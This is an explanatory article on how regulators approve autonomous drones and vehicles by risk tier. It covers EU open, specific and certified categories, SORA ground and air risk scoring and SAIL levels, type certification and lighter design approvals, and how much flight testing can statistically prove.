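# Regulating autonomous systems by risk tier: type certification, geofencing and operating permits

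## Approving the machine, the operator and the place

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each action. Examples include a drone on a programmed delivery route, a driverless taxi and a cargo ship with nobody on the bridge. Each can injure people who never agreed to take part, so governments set conditions on their use. Regulators seldom do this in one ruling. They make up to four decisions, often in different offices: whether the design is safe, whether the operator is competent, where and when the machine may run, and whether anyone may sell its services.

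European drone law uses the word "autonomous" more narrowly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the main EU law on drone flights, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. As Truxal and Scott explain in *The regulation of unmanned aircraft systems in the European Union* (2024), a drone that follows pre-programmed instructions while the pilot can still intervene is automatic, not autonomous. Losing the radio link does not make a flight autonomous either.

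### Four decisions

Suppose a company wants to fly spare parts by drone between two factories on opposite sides of a town. Someone has to judge how likely the drone is to crash, and someone has to check that the company and its pilots are competent. The route and the hours also matter, since a flight over a school at noon endangers more people than the same flight at midnight. If the company charges for deliveries, a regulator may attach further conditions to the sale.

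The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*, treats operator registration, pilot competency and authorisation of riskier flights as separate requirements, and a given flight may need one, two or all three. EASA compares the registration to a car's and the pilot's certificate to a driving licence. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the others, so if the registration lapses, flights may be illegal even though the pilot's certificate is still valid. The threshold for registration is low. In most cases, operators must register if their drone has a camera or other sensor able to capture personal data, weighs 250 grams or more, or can strike with more than 80 joules of energy. A 1 kg drone reaches that energy at about 45 km/h, an ordinary speed for a drone.

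European and American practice differ on the fourth decision. *The Basic Premises of EU Regulations Regarding the Safety of Unmanned Aircraft* (Kasprzyk, 2022) sets out the European premise that requirements should follow from risk, so whether a flight needs authorisation should not depend solely on whether it is commercial. US regulators apply separate rules, Part 135, to on-demand commercial deliveries. DRONELIFE likens these rules to those for the EU's strictest drone category.

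### Forms of approval

A type certificate is an aviation authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety requirements that apply to it. In the EU, EASA issues the certificate to the company that designed the aircraft. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps. First, the company presents its project, and the requirements in force on the date of application become the starting point, or "certification basis". Second, the company proposes how it will prove compliance with each requirement, including those for novel features. Third, it proves compliance through analysis, simulation, flight tests, and ground tests such as those for bird strikes and metal fatigue. This is the longest step, and EASA's experts review documents and witness tests in a level of detail that depends on the risk. Fourth, if the evidence satisfies them, EASA issues the certificate. EASA allows five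 years for a large aircraft project and can extend that period.

According to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be enough to cause it. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach that total.

A type certificate covers only the design. *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes it from the production certificate, which a manufacturer earns by showing that its factory can turn out copies that match the approved design. Each aircraft then needs a certificate of airworthiness. For drones in Europe, national aviation authorities issue this certificate on the basis of EASA's type certificate, as EASA's *Drone Regulatory System* explains. A type certificate is therefore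 not in itself permission to operate an aircraft, as GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a textbook extract, states explicitly.

Type approval is the equivalent for road vehicles. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, or a system or component within one, meets the technical requirements. The authority can designate an outside laboratory, called a "technical service", to run the tests. The manufacturer receives a type-approval certificate, then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, stating that the vehicle matches the approved type. Registration then authorises the individual vehicle to enter traffic. Governments are now extending this system to the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. On 30 July 2026 the United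 Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on approving vehicles with such systems. The draft will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force.

The United States has no type approval for cars. It relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares compliance and the authority checks and enforces afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards but does not certify that any vehicle meets them, according to its *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026). The law requires the manufacturer to take "reasonable care" when it certifies its vehicles. The manufacturer labels each vehicle itself and receives no certificate from the agency. It has until 30 days after production begins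 to send NHTSA its name and a description of its products. NHTSA periodically tests vehicles already on the market. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect, or whose vehicle fails a standard, must notify owners and provide a remedy, and each violation can cost it up to $27,168.

For the buyer of an ordinary car, type approval and self-certification differ mostly in when someone outside the manufacturer checks the evidence. Type approval requires this check before the first sale, which delays new designs. Self-certification lets them reach the road sooner, but the public bears the risk of a wrong declaration until someone notices the error.

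An operating authorisation permits a named operator to use a system in stated places and conditions. For drones in the EU, the operator applies to the aviation authority of the country where it is registered, with a risk assessment and a list of the measures it will take to reduce the risk. The authority grants permission if it considers those measures adequate. Under the European Commission's rules, the authorisation covers one or more operations, specifies times, locations or both, and lists the safety measures precisely. An operator with a strong enough organisation can instead obtain a light UAS (unmanned aircraft system) operator certificate. Depending on the certificate's privileges, the holder may not have to request permission for each new operation.

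### Why the rules come in tiers

International air law began with nearly the same rule for every pilotless aircraft. Truxal and Scott trace it to a 1929 treaty amendment, which barred such aircraft from flying over another state's territory without special authorisation. The Chicago Convention of 1944, still the main treaty on civil aviation, kept nearly the same wording. Case-by-case permission worked while such aircraft were rare and mostly military, but EASA counts more than 1.7 million basic pilot certificates issued since the EU's common drone rules took effect at the end of 2020.

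Requiring full certification for all of those drones would make little sense. According to rough figures on Encyclopedia.pub, certifying even a simple aircraft with up to three seats costs around $1 million, and certifying an airliner costs hundreds of millions. No farmer would pay a share of that cost to photograph a field, and flying over an empty field is hardly dangerous enough to justify it. But a rule light enough for the farmer would do little to protect a stadium crowd beneath a heavy drone. Regulators therefore sort uses into risk tiers, so that uses with similar risk must meet the same level of requirements.

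For drones, the risk tier depends more on the flight than on the aircraft. The *Roadmap for drone operations in the European Union (EU)*, an informal policy paper from 2016, points out that the same drone poses completely different risks over a city centre and over the Atlantic. Aviation rules had traditionally started from the aircraft, but the paper proposed starting from the operation. The Commission's regulation follows this approach, and its requirements depend on population density, surface characteristics and the presence of buildings as well as on the machine.

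This is also why the separate decisions trade off against each other. The danger to people on the ground is roughly the rate at which a drone goes out of control multiplied by the chance that the resulting crash kills someone. Suppose a drone goes out of control once in 10,000 flight hours. If one crash in 100 kills someone over a suburb, the drone causes one death per million flight hours there. If only one crash in 10,000 does so over farmland, it causes one death per 100 million hours. To make the drone as safe over the suburb as it is over farmland, the manufacturer would have to make it 100 times as reliable and prove that it had done so.

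An authority can accept weaker proof of a drone's design if the operator keeps the drone over fields. The authority then depends on the drone staying there, so it needs less evidence about the motors and more about the operator's procedures and the geofence, a boundary set in coordinates that triggers a warning or an automatic response when the drone reaches it. Developers of driverless cars make a similar trade-off when they limit a system to an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they designed it to work.

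EASA bases its scrutiny of drones on the risk of the operation. HSToday reported that the agency would issue a full type certificate for drones in high-risk operations and a lighter "design verification report" for those in medium-risk ones.

### Open, specific and certified

The EU's drone rules are the plainest example of such a hierarchy. The Commission's regulation puts every flight into one of three categories.

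| Category | Flights | What the operator needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The drone weighs under 25 kg, stays in the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, keeps a safe distance from people and never flies over crowds. It carries no dangerous goods and drops nothing. | No authorisation and no declaration for the flight |
| Specific | The flight breaks at least one limit of the open category but does not belong in the certified one. | An authorisation from the national authority, or in some standard cases a declaration |
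| Certified | A certified drone flies over crowds, carries people, or carries dangerous goods that could put others at high risk in an accident. The authority can add any flight whose risk it cannot otherwise bring down far enough. | A certified drone, a certified operator and, where applicable, a licensed pilot |

The legal term for a crowd is an "assembly of people", and the test is whether those present are packed too densely to move away. The number of people doesn't matter, so a few dozen pressed against a barrier could qualify even though a larger group strolling across a park might not.

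In the open category, most of the protection has to come from the product. The *Roadmap* calls this "buy and fly". The buyer may know nothing about aviation, so the manufacturer must build in the safety features. The EU borrows this approach from consumer-product law. Manufacturers mark the drone to show that it meets the requirements for its class, as they would a toy, and no aviation authority inspects the design first. The *Roadmap* also proposed that the police enforce the flying rules, as they do traffic law, leaving aviation inspectors free for riskier flights. EASA allows automatic drones in this category but excludes autonomous ones, on the grounds that a drone able to handle emergencies without a pilot needs more verification than the open category provides.

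The specific category covers all remaining flights, which vary widely. EASA recommends that applicants assess them with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that an international group of regulators developed. For some common operations, the regulator has already done the assessment and published the result as a "standard scenario". An operator that declares it will follow the scenario needs no authorisation. One such scenario, as Kasprzyk describes it, covers flights beyond the pilot's sight with a drone of up to 25 kg, no higher than 120 metres and no more than 2 km away, with observers helping.

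In the certified category, the highest risk tier, regulators approve the aircraft, the operator and the crew, much as they do in ordinary aviation. Aircraft in the specific category may also need certification if the risk assessment calls for it. In May 2019 a drone on a test flight for Swiss Post activated its emergency parachute, but the rescue system malfunctioned and the aircraft crashed near a kindergarten yard. EASA cited the accident when it tightened the assessment of ground risk in 2020. Kasprzyk expected the change to mean that drones heavier than 4 kg would generally need certification to fly out of sight over inhabited areas. EASA has since adopted a newer version of the risk assessment method, SORA 2.5, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft*.

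The boundaries can also be too strict. *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations*, published by Unmanned Airspace, cites EASA figures showing that about 70% of the operations national authorities approve in the specific category are flights in built-up areas within the pilot's sight. EASA regards these flights as repetitive, low in risk and better suited to the open category, yet each still requires a risk assessment and a lengthy approval. If EASA is right, authorities spend much of their effort on the flights that need it least. The agency ran a survey until May 2026 on widening the open category and amending the standard scenarios. Other proposals would tighten the rules for lighter drones. In September, Fred (2026) reported in *Réglementation européenne* on proposed new requirements for drones heavier than 100 grams.

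## How drone operations are sorted into risk tiers

The specific category is broad, so it has its own tiers. Unless a flight fits a standard scenario or one of EASA's predefined risk assessments, the operator normally uses SORA, a ten-step procedure that assigns the flight one of six levels based on the drone, the ground and the airspace. The level determines how much the operator must prove and who checks the evidence.

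The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS) developed the method. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) lists contributors from dozens of aviation authorities, including those of the United States and China. It also lists staff of DJI, Wing, Zipline and Amazon Prime Air, so companies that fly or sell drones helped write the method. The first public version dates from 2017, version 2.0 from 2019 and version 2.5 from May 2024.

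EASA adopted a European edition of SORA version 2.5 in September 2025. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), operators and national authorities had used the older version for nearly four years and wanted clearer, simpler text. *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) classes SORA as an "acceptable means of compliance", a non-binding standard that operators can use to show they meet the law. The decision also leaves version 2.0 in force. EASA recommended that countries accept applications under it for six more months, but each country sets its own date.

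### The safety targets

EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets one safety target for people on the ground and two for people in the air. Drones should cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Where pilots mostly avoid other aircraft by sight, chiefly in uncontrolled airspace, there should be fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours. Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, there should be fewer than one per billion. JARUS chose these values so that drones would put bystanders at no greater risk than crewed aircraft do, a level it regards as socially acceptable.

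The ground-risk target caps the rate of lost control multiplied by the chance that a loss of control kills someone. EASA's definition of loss of control includes any situation that the planned contingency procedures cannot handle or whose outcome depends largely on luck. An unplanned emergency landing counts even if it happens inside the approved area.

SORA uses the drone and the place where it flies to estimate the chance that a loss of control would kill someone, then works out how often control can be lost. A commenter in one of EASA's consultations explained that the target death rate is the same at every level, but this chance varies. At level III it is about one in 1,000, so an operator that loses control once in 1,000 hours just meets the target of one death per million hours.

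### Ground risk

In step 1, the operator describes the flight in detail. In step 2, the operator looks up a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and top speed and on how many people live or work below.

| People per square km | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (controlled ground) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
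| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

Controlled ground is an area that the operator keeps clear of outsiders. Among the other rows, each has ten times as many people as the one above. The "critical area", the ground that a crashing drone sweeps, also grows tenfold with each column to the right. EASA puts it at 6.5 square metres for the smallest drone class and 65,000 for the largest. The risk class is therefore roughly a logarithm of the number of people a crash would hit, so one extra point means about ten times the risk.

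*AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's adaptation of the method, defines size as the wingspan or, for rotorcraft, the greatest distance between blade tips, and speed as the fastest the drone can fly. Planning to fly more slowly doesn't lower the score at this step, since a drone out of control may exceed the planned speed. If size and speed fall in different columns, the higher one applies. A drone of up to 250 grams that flies no faster than 25 m/s scores 1 anywhere except over a crowd.

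The score depends on the most densely populated part of the ground beneath the approved flying area and a buffer around it, where a drone that strays should come down. By the simplest rule, the buffer is about as wide as the drone's maximum flying height, but some designs need a much wider one. In one of EASA's examples, a fixed-wing drone at about 150 metres needs a buffer of 2,990 metres if its motor cuts out and it can still glide, but only 151 metres if its control surfaces lock so that it cannot glide. A town two kilometres from the route would count only in the first case.

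### Robustness and credits

In Step 3, the operator can lower the class by reducing the risk, but only if the measure is robust enough. Robustness depends on integrity, which is how much the measure reduces the risk, and assurance, which is how certain anyone can be that it does. The lower of the two sets the robustness, so a parachute with medium integrity and low assurance has low robustness, which is not enough for a parachute to lower the class.

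The levels of assurance differ mainly in who looks at the evidence. At the low level, the applicant declares that the measure works, and the authority may ask for evidence later. At the medium level, the declaration must cite specific evidence, which the applicant submits unless it followed a method EASA has published. At the high level, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim before permission is granted.

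SORA offers four kinds of credit:

- Sheltering earns one point at low robustness if most people below are likely to be under a roof. It earns two at medium robustness if the operator also restricts its hours, for example to night-time, and shows that even more people are then indoors.
- Restrictions on time and place earn one point at medium robustness or two at high. An operator might cross a market square only when the market is closed.
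- Observation of the ground earns one point if the crew can see most of the area and steer around people.
- A softer impact, usually with a parachute, earns one point at medium robustness or two at high.

A one-point credit generally requires a 90% cut in risk, and a two-point credit requires a 99% cut. Night flying cannot count under both of the first two headings. If the class is still above 7 after all credits, the operator must change the plan or move to the certified category.

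The sheltering credit is easy to get. EASA cites a review of studies which found that people generally spend at most 10% of their time outdoors, and it expects drones under 25 kg not to break through buildings, except for weak structures such as tents and glass roofs. At low robustness, the operator only has to declare that the drone is under that weight and that the area is built up, with no large outdoor crowds below. The operator of nearly any ordinary delivery drone flying over a town could declare this. But the 10% is an average over the whole year, and the operator gets the same one-point credit for flying over back gardens on a sunny Saturday, when more people are likely to be outside.

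### Air risk

Steps 4 to 6 deal with crewed aircraft. The operator assigns the airspace to one of four air risk classes. Norway's civil aviation authority labels these by the rate of encounters with crewed aircraft: extremely low (a), low (b), medium (c) and high (d). EASA's flowchart sorts airspace by altitude, whether controllers manage it, distance from airports and whether the ground below is urban or rural.

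Class a is for places where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The UK CAA's examples include the air within 100 feet of a building and the first 50 feet above private property. EASA mentions parts of northern Sweden.

An operator can lower the class in step 5 by limiting where and when the drone flies. Keeping the drone in sight, or posting observers who watch the sky and talk to the pilot in real time, lowers the class by one, but never to class a. EASA provides a formula for the greatest distance at which a drone counts as in sight. For a multirotor 2.5 metres across, that distance is about 840 metres in good visibility.

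Step 6 covers the remaining collision risk. In every class, a pilot or observer who can see the surrounding airspace is enough protection. A drone flying out of sight must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, and the required performance rises with the class. In class b, below 500 feet, EASA expects the drone to avoid them mostly by descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft do not fly. In class d, it must fit in with ordinary traffic and follow the same airspace rules.

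### The six levels

Step 7 combines the two scores into a specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL. EASA presents this step as a grid, but the result is always the higher of the levels that the two scores require. The table below lists those levels and their consequences. The loss-of-control limits for SAIL IV to VI come from EASA. Those for SAIL I to III follow the formula in the technical paper *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, which sets the rate at ten to the power of minus the SAIL.

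| SAIL | Final ground class | Air class | Limit on losses of control | Safety objectives to show (at high robustness) | Proof of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | a | 1 in 10 flight hours | 8 (0) | Designer's declaration |
| II | 3 | b | 1 in 100 | 11 (0) | Designer's declaration |
| III | 4 | – | 1 in 1,000 | 16 (1) | Designer's declaration |
| IV | 5 | c | 1 in 10,000 | 17 (4) | Design verification report from EASA |
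| V | 6 | – | 1 in 100,000 | 17 (15) | Type certificate from EASA |
| VI | 7 | d | 1 in 1 million | 17 (17) | Type certificate from EASA |

Because the higher level determines the SAIL, reducing the lesser risk may not lower it. An operator in air class c that brings its ground class from 5 down to 2 stays at SAIL IV until it moves to quieter airspace.

Step 8 sets the containment requirements, which specify how reliably the drone must stay inside its approved area. In step 9, the SAIL determines which of 17 operational safety objectives the operator must demonstrate, and how robustly. The objectives cover the design, maintenance, radio link, crew training and fitness, procedures and weather. At SAIL I, only eight apply, all at low robustness, and the operator need not show the authority that its organisation is competent. At SAIL II, the operator's manual must contain checklists and procedures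 for training and maintenance. At SAIL III, the authority audits the organisation before the first flight. At SAIL IV and above, the operator needs an organisational approval, such as the light UAS operator certificate.

Step 10 gathers everything into a "comprehensive safety portfolio", a form of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. EASA advises operators to ask the authority to confirm the results of the first nine steps before collecting evidence, since a mistake in the ground class would change all the later requirements. EASA explains that for low-risk flights, those within sight and up to SAIL II, the authority may check only a table that matches each requirement to its evidence, and can authorise the flights without receiving the operations manual.

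### One drone over a suburb and a city

A multirotor that is 2.5 metres across, has a top speed of 30 m/s and flies in Class B airspace falls in the second column of the ground risk table for both size and speed. It scores 6 over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre and 7 over a dense city with fewer than 50,000.

Suppose a drone weighs less than 25 kg, so the operator claims one point for sheltering. The drone also has a parachute, and the operator can claim a second point because the designer has evidence that the parachute cuts the risk to people below by about 90%.

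| Flight | Ground class | SAIL | Proof of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, with both credits | 6, reduced to 4 | III | Designer's declaration |
| Suburb, without credits | 6 | V | Type certificate |
| Dense city, with both credits | 7, reduced to 5 | IV | Design verification report |
| Dense city, without credits | 7 | VI | Type certificate |

The drone needs a type certificate even over the suburb unless the two credits apply. If they do, the national authority may accept the designer's own declaration there, using methods for SAIL III that EASA published in the summer of 2025 (EASA, 2025). Over the city, EASA itself has to examine the design.

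If EASA verified that a better parachute opened automatically and cut the risk by 99%, the parachute would earn two points. The city flight would then fall to class 4 and SAIL III, and EASA's report could cover only the parachute instead of the whole drone. A company might well prefer to prove one component thoroughly.

The airspace matters just as much. In air class c, both mitigated flights are rated SAIL IV, so the suburban flight no longer gets a lighter tier than the city flight. The UK CAA's text, before an amendment due in October 2026, places ordinary uncontrolled airspace in class c at any height, because unknown aircraft may fly low without warning. A British operator would therefore need to keep the drone in sight, or take other measures, to use the lighter tier over the suburb.

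Urban flights can easily reach the top risk levels. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) applied an earlier version of SORA to a medical delivery drone that crossed busy roads and crowded areas. The operation was rated SAIL V, and would have been SAIL VI without one further mitigation. It received no credit for a thinly populated buffer because there was none along the route. Version 2.5 is more favorable to such flights in one respect, because it gives separate credit for sheltering.

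### How closely the tiers track the risk

Each population band spans about a factor of ten, so a suburb with 600 people per square kilometre scores the same as one with 4,900. A density of 5,100, which is 4% higher, raises the class by one, and the drone in the example then needs an examination by EASA instead of a declaration by its designer.

EASA's own figures allow a rough estimate of the error. A crash in the second column sweeps 65 square metres, an area that holds about a third of a person on average at 5,000 people per square kilometre. If every loss of control ended in a crash that killed anyone within that area, the two credits would reduce deaths to one per 300 losses of control. SAIL III allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours, which gives about three deaths per million hours, or three times the target. At 1,500 people per square kilometre, the flight would roughly meet the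 target. An error of that size is unsurprising in a scale that moves in steps of ten, but it means that not every flight in a tier is guaranteed to meet the target.

Other assumptions make the method stricter. According to EASA, the critical areas assume a fixed-wing crash, which sweeps more ground than other kinds. A multirotor that falls straight down would usually endanger fewer people than the table implies, and its operator can ask for a lower class on that basis. But a commenter in another EASA consultation objected that the method was not always conservative, because a drone that would fall vertically with its engines off might also fly into the ground under power at a shallow angle and sweep a much larger area. EASA partially accepted the comment.

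The rule that a route's most densely populated segment determines its requirements is also strict. Suppose a route spends 98% of its time over farmland and 2% over a suburb with 100 times as many people per square kilometre. The average risk is about 3% of the risk over the suburb, yet the operator must meet the suburb's requirements throughout. A good argument for the rule is that people in the suburb face the full risk while the drone is overhead, however long it spends over farmland. The rule also gives operators a reason to plan routes around towns.

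Census maps record where people live, so they typically show shopping, leisure and industrial areas as empty. EASA points out that these areas may be crowded at certain times of day. An authority can require maps with higher population figures for such places, then give operators extra credit if they show that few people are present when they fly.

Air risk has a weaker numerical basis. The targets are precise, but the four classes are qualitative, and EASA warns that special events or other local conditions can make the classes wrong. The UK CAA calls encounter rates "difficult to predict in a generalised model" and gives them only a limited role in the first classification. Two authorities could reasonably put the same airspace in different classes. This would matter because moving from class b to class c can raise a flight from SAIL II to SAIL IV.

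The step from the SAIL to the safety objectives is another weak point. EASA states that the SAIL is not quantitative, and describes the 17 objectives as the accumulated experience of many experts. An authority checks training records, manuals and design evidence, but does not normally measure whether the operator loses control once in 1,000 hours or once in 300. Under the UK text, an application using the method "shall be assumed" to meet the target, while the UK CAA works with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind it. It seems fair to treat the SAIL as a reasonable ranking of flights, and the death rate attached to it as a design goal that still needs checking against experience.

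The target is also a rate, so it doesn't limit the total number of deaths. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year could kill nine people annually and still comply.

SORA's risk score counts only deaths, so it does not include injuries that people survive or collisions between two drones. It also omits damage to critical infrastructure, because countries differ in how sensitive they are to it and the risk is hard to quantify. EASA recommends assessing that risk separately with the organisation that runs the site. Other rules cover privacy, security, insurance and environmental protection, although an authority may consider further kinds of harm when it decides on an application.

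Cybersecurity is the most debatable of these omissions, because a hacker who takes over a drone causes the loss of control that SORA is meant to limit. JARUS had included detailed cybersecurity requirements, but EASA removed them from the European edition because it considered them insufficiently proportionate. EASA instead recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III. The drone over the suburb is at SAIL III, just below the levels where EASA emphasizes this assessment.

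### Tiers by weight and impact energy

Other countries base their tiers more on the aircraft itself. China's interim regulation on uncrewed aircraft, in force since January 2024, sorts them into five classes, mainly by weight. Micro drones weigh less than 250 grams empty. Light drones weigh at most 4 kg empty and 7 kg at take-off, and small drones at most 15 kg empty and 25 kg at take-off. Medium drones weigh up to 150 kg at take-off, and anything heavier is large. The lighter classes must also meet technical requirements or limits on speed. Medium and large drones need airworthiness approval, while the three lighter classes must meet product standards instead.

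The United States uses impact energy specifically to decide whether a small drone may fly over people. Under FAA rules from 2021, a drone of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) qualifies for the first category if it has no exposed rotors that could cut skin. A drone in the second category must not be able to injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules), roughly the energy of a 1 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The third category raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but bars flights over open-air crowds and restricts other flights over people. The fourth category admits drones with an airworthiness certificate.

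A weight limit is much easier to apply than SORA. An inspector needs only a scale, and a buyer knows the tier before choosing a route. Impact energy is more closely related to harm, but measuring it requires testing. Neither measure accounts for how many people are below, so authorities have to limit that risk with separate rules on where drones may fly.

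## Type certification of uncrewed aircraft and its lighter substitutes

A drone in the EU needs a type certificate at the top two SORA risk levels, SAIL V and VI. The lower levels require some of the same evidence, but the designer is often the one who judges it.

### From application to certificate

A manufacturer that wants to sell a cargo drone for SAIL V flights over towns applies to EASA, and the two agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. For this kind of drone, the list starts with Special Condition Light-UAS, which EASA publishes in separate versions for medium and high risk. An authority normally writes a special condition when its existing rules do not cover some feature of an aircraft.

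The requirements mostly state results, so the manufacturer and EASA must also agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will prove that the drone meets each requirement. EASA has a method for showing that a drone's systems are safe at SAIL V and VI. The applicant lists the drone's functions, such as holding altitude, and the ways each could fail, then grades the effects. The more serious the effect, the rarer the failure must be. A more serious effect also raises the development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function and its hardware and software.

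EASA's *Comment-Response Document* records 106 comments on a 2024 draft of this method. EASA assumes that a failure that brings the drone down will kill someone, even inside its approved flying area, unless a mitigation applies. At SAIL VI, a catastrophic failure condition may occur no more than about once in 100 million flight hours. Several commenters called such thresholds arbitrary and stricter than those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that they follow from SORA's safety targets.

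The threshold looks severe beside SORA's limit for SAIL VI, one loss of control per million hours, because the threshold applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, while SORA's limit covers all causes together. If a drone had 50 such conditions and each just met the threshold, together they would use up half of SORA's limit, leaving the other half for crew errors and all other causes.

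Commenters also complained about the sharp increase in requirements from SAIL IV to SAIL V. EASA made no fundamental change, though it lowered the assurance level for failures with less serious effects. One commenter's figures suggest that about one loss of control in 10 at SAIL V would kill someone, which supports a stricter regime at that level.

The manufacturer then produces the evidence through tests and analysis, which have to cover the control unit as well as the aircraft because part of the cockpit is on the ground. EASA's method assumes one aircraft per control unit, so a company that wants one pilot to supervise 20 drones would need a further agreement. The method leaves cybersecurity and resistance to electromagnetic interference to other procedures.

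If the evidence satisfies EASA, it issues the certificate with a data sheet that records the drone's limits, such as its maximum weight and speed. The production and airworthiness certificates must still follow, as for any aircraft. In China, EHang obtained the three equivalent approvals for its pilotless EH216-S between October 2023 and April 2024.

### Declarations and design verification reports

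Up to SAIL III, the designer can declare that the drone meets the requirements. *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III*, from Unmanned Airspace, describes the methods EASA proposed in 2025 to complete the set for such declarations. They cover the designer's organisation, the flight manual, the structure and the control of design changes. A declaration describes one particular design, so it may no longer be true if the designer later substitutes a cheaper motor or rewrites the flight software. No authority has examined the original design closely enough to notice.

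At SAIL IV, EASA examines the design and issues a design verification report. According to Unmanned Airspace, the report falls outside Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft, although the designer uses the same family of special conditions as an applicant for a certificate. EASA publishes a table of the methods and industry standards it accepts for each requirement, but a designer can propose another method.

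In a 2019 concept paper, EASA planned to require certification at SAIL V and VI and for flights beyond the pilot's sight in urban areas. Under that plan, a town delivery drone rated SAIL III would have needed a certificate, while today its designer can make a declaration. The paper also let manufacturers seek a certificate voluntarily at lower levels. A certificate separates the manufacturer's responsibility from the operator's, which could help a company that sells one model to hundreds of operators.

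Aniculaesei (2026), in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, identifies a weakness in the lighter approvals. EU drone rules set out what a safe operation requires but not how engineers should develop and verify the software. An approval may limit a drone to 120 metres, for example, without specifying how the software should allow for an altimeter that reads five metres low. Aniculaesei proposes deriving software requirements from the operating limits and tracing them through design and testing, with more rigour for riskier operations. That would add cost at the risk levels where approval is meant to be cheap, but some of the work would carry over to a drone's next approval.

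### The FAA's special class

The FAA can certify an aircraft that fits none of its existing categories as a "special class", using requirements put together for that aircraft. In 2020 it adopted a policy of certifying certain drones that carry no people as a special class. It then published criteria for individual models, including Matternet's M2 delivery drone, which received its type certificate in September 2022.

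These criteria rely heavily on durability and reliability testing, in which the manufacturer flies the whole drone in the conditions its customers will meet. The flights must cover the extremes of weight, wind, temperature and distance, and the largest number of drones the manufacturer wants one pilot to supervise. During these tests, no failure may cause a crash, a loss of control, an exit from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. Once a drone begins the tests, all its flights count, so the manufacturer cannot leave out those that go badly. In separate tests, engineers cause likely faults, such as a lost radio link or a failed motor, and check that the drone stays under control and inside its area.

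The criteria set no universal number of flight hours. The FAA agrees on the total with each applicant as part of the means of compliance. The agency's Part 108 proposal of August 2025 relies on declarations by manufacturers instead.

### How much flight testing can prove

If a drone loses control at random, a manufacturer that flies it for *n* hours without a loss of control can say with 95% confidence that the average rate of loss is below 3/*n* per flight hour. At an average rate of *r* losses per flight hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is e^(−*rn*), which is about 5% when *rn* equals 3. So if the true rate were above 3/*n*, the drone would fly *n* hours without a loss less than 5% of the time.

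Showing fewer than one loss per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a loss. The table applies the same rule to SORA's limits, for a test fleet of 20 drones that each fly eight hours a day.

| SAIL | Limit on losses of control | Clean hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 19 days |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 months |
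| V | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 years |
| VI | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 51 years |

Flight testing alone is a realistic way to meet the limit at SAIL III, and perhaps at SAIL IV for a company with enough money and time. At higher levels, testing would take so long that the drone would be obsolete before it was finished.

Even a good drone can fail a test that tolerates no losses of control. A drone that loses control half as often as the limit allows has a 78% chance of failing, and one that loses control a tenth as often as the limit allows still has about a 25% chance. After one loss, the manufacturer needs a total of about 4.7 million flight hours, rather than three million, to support the same claim of no more than one loss per million hours.

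Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind for cars in *Driving to Safety*, published by RAND in 2016, when driverless fleets were small. They took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard to match. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse. They estimated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

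The arithmetic also holds only if the design and the conditions stay the same. A major software update can change the failure rate, so hours flown before the update are weaker evidence of the new version's reliability. Hours flown over farmland in calm weather provide little evidence of how the aircraft will perform in gusts between tall buildings.

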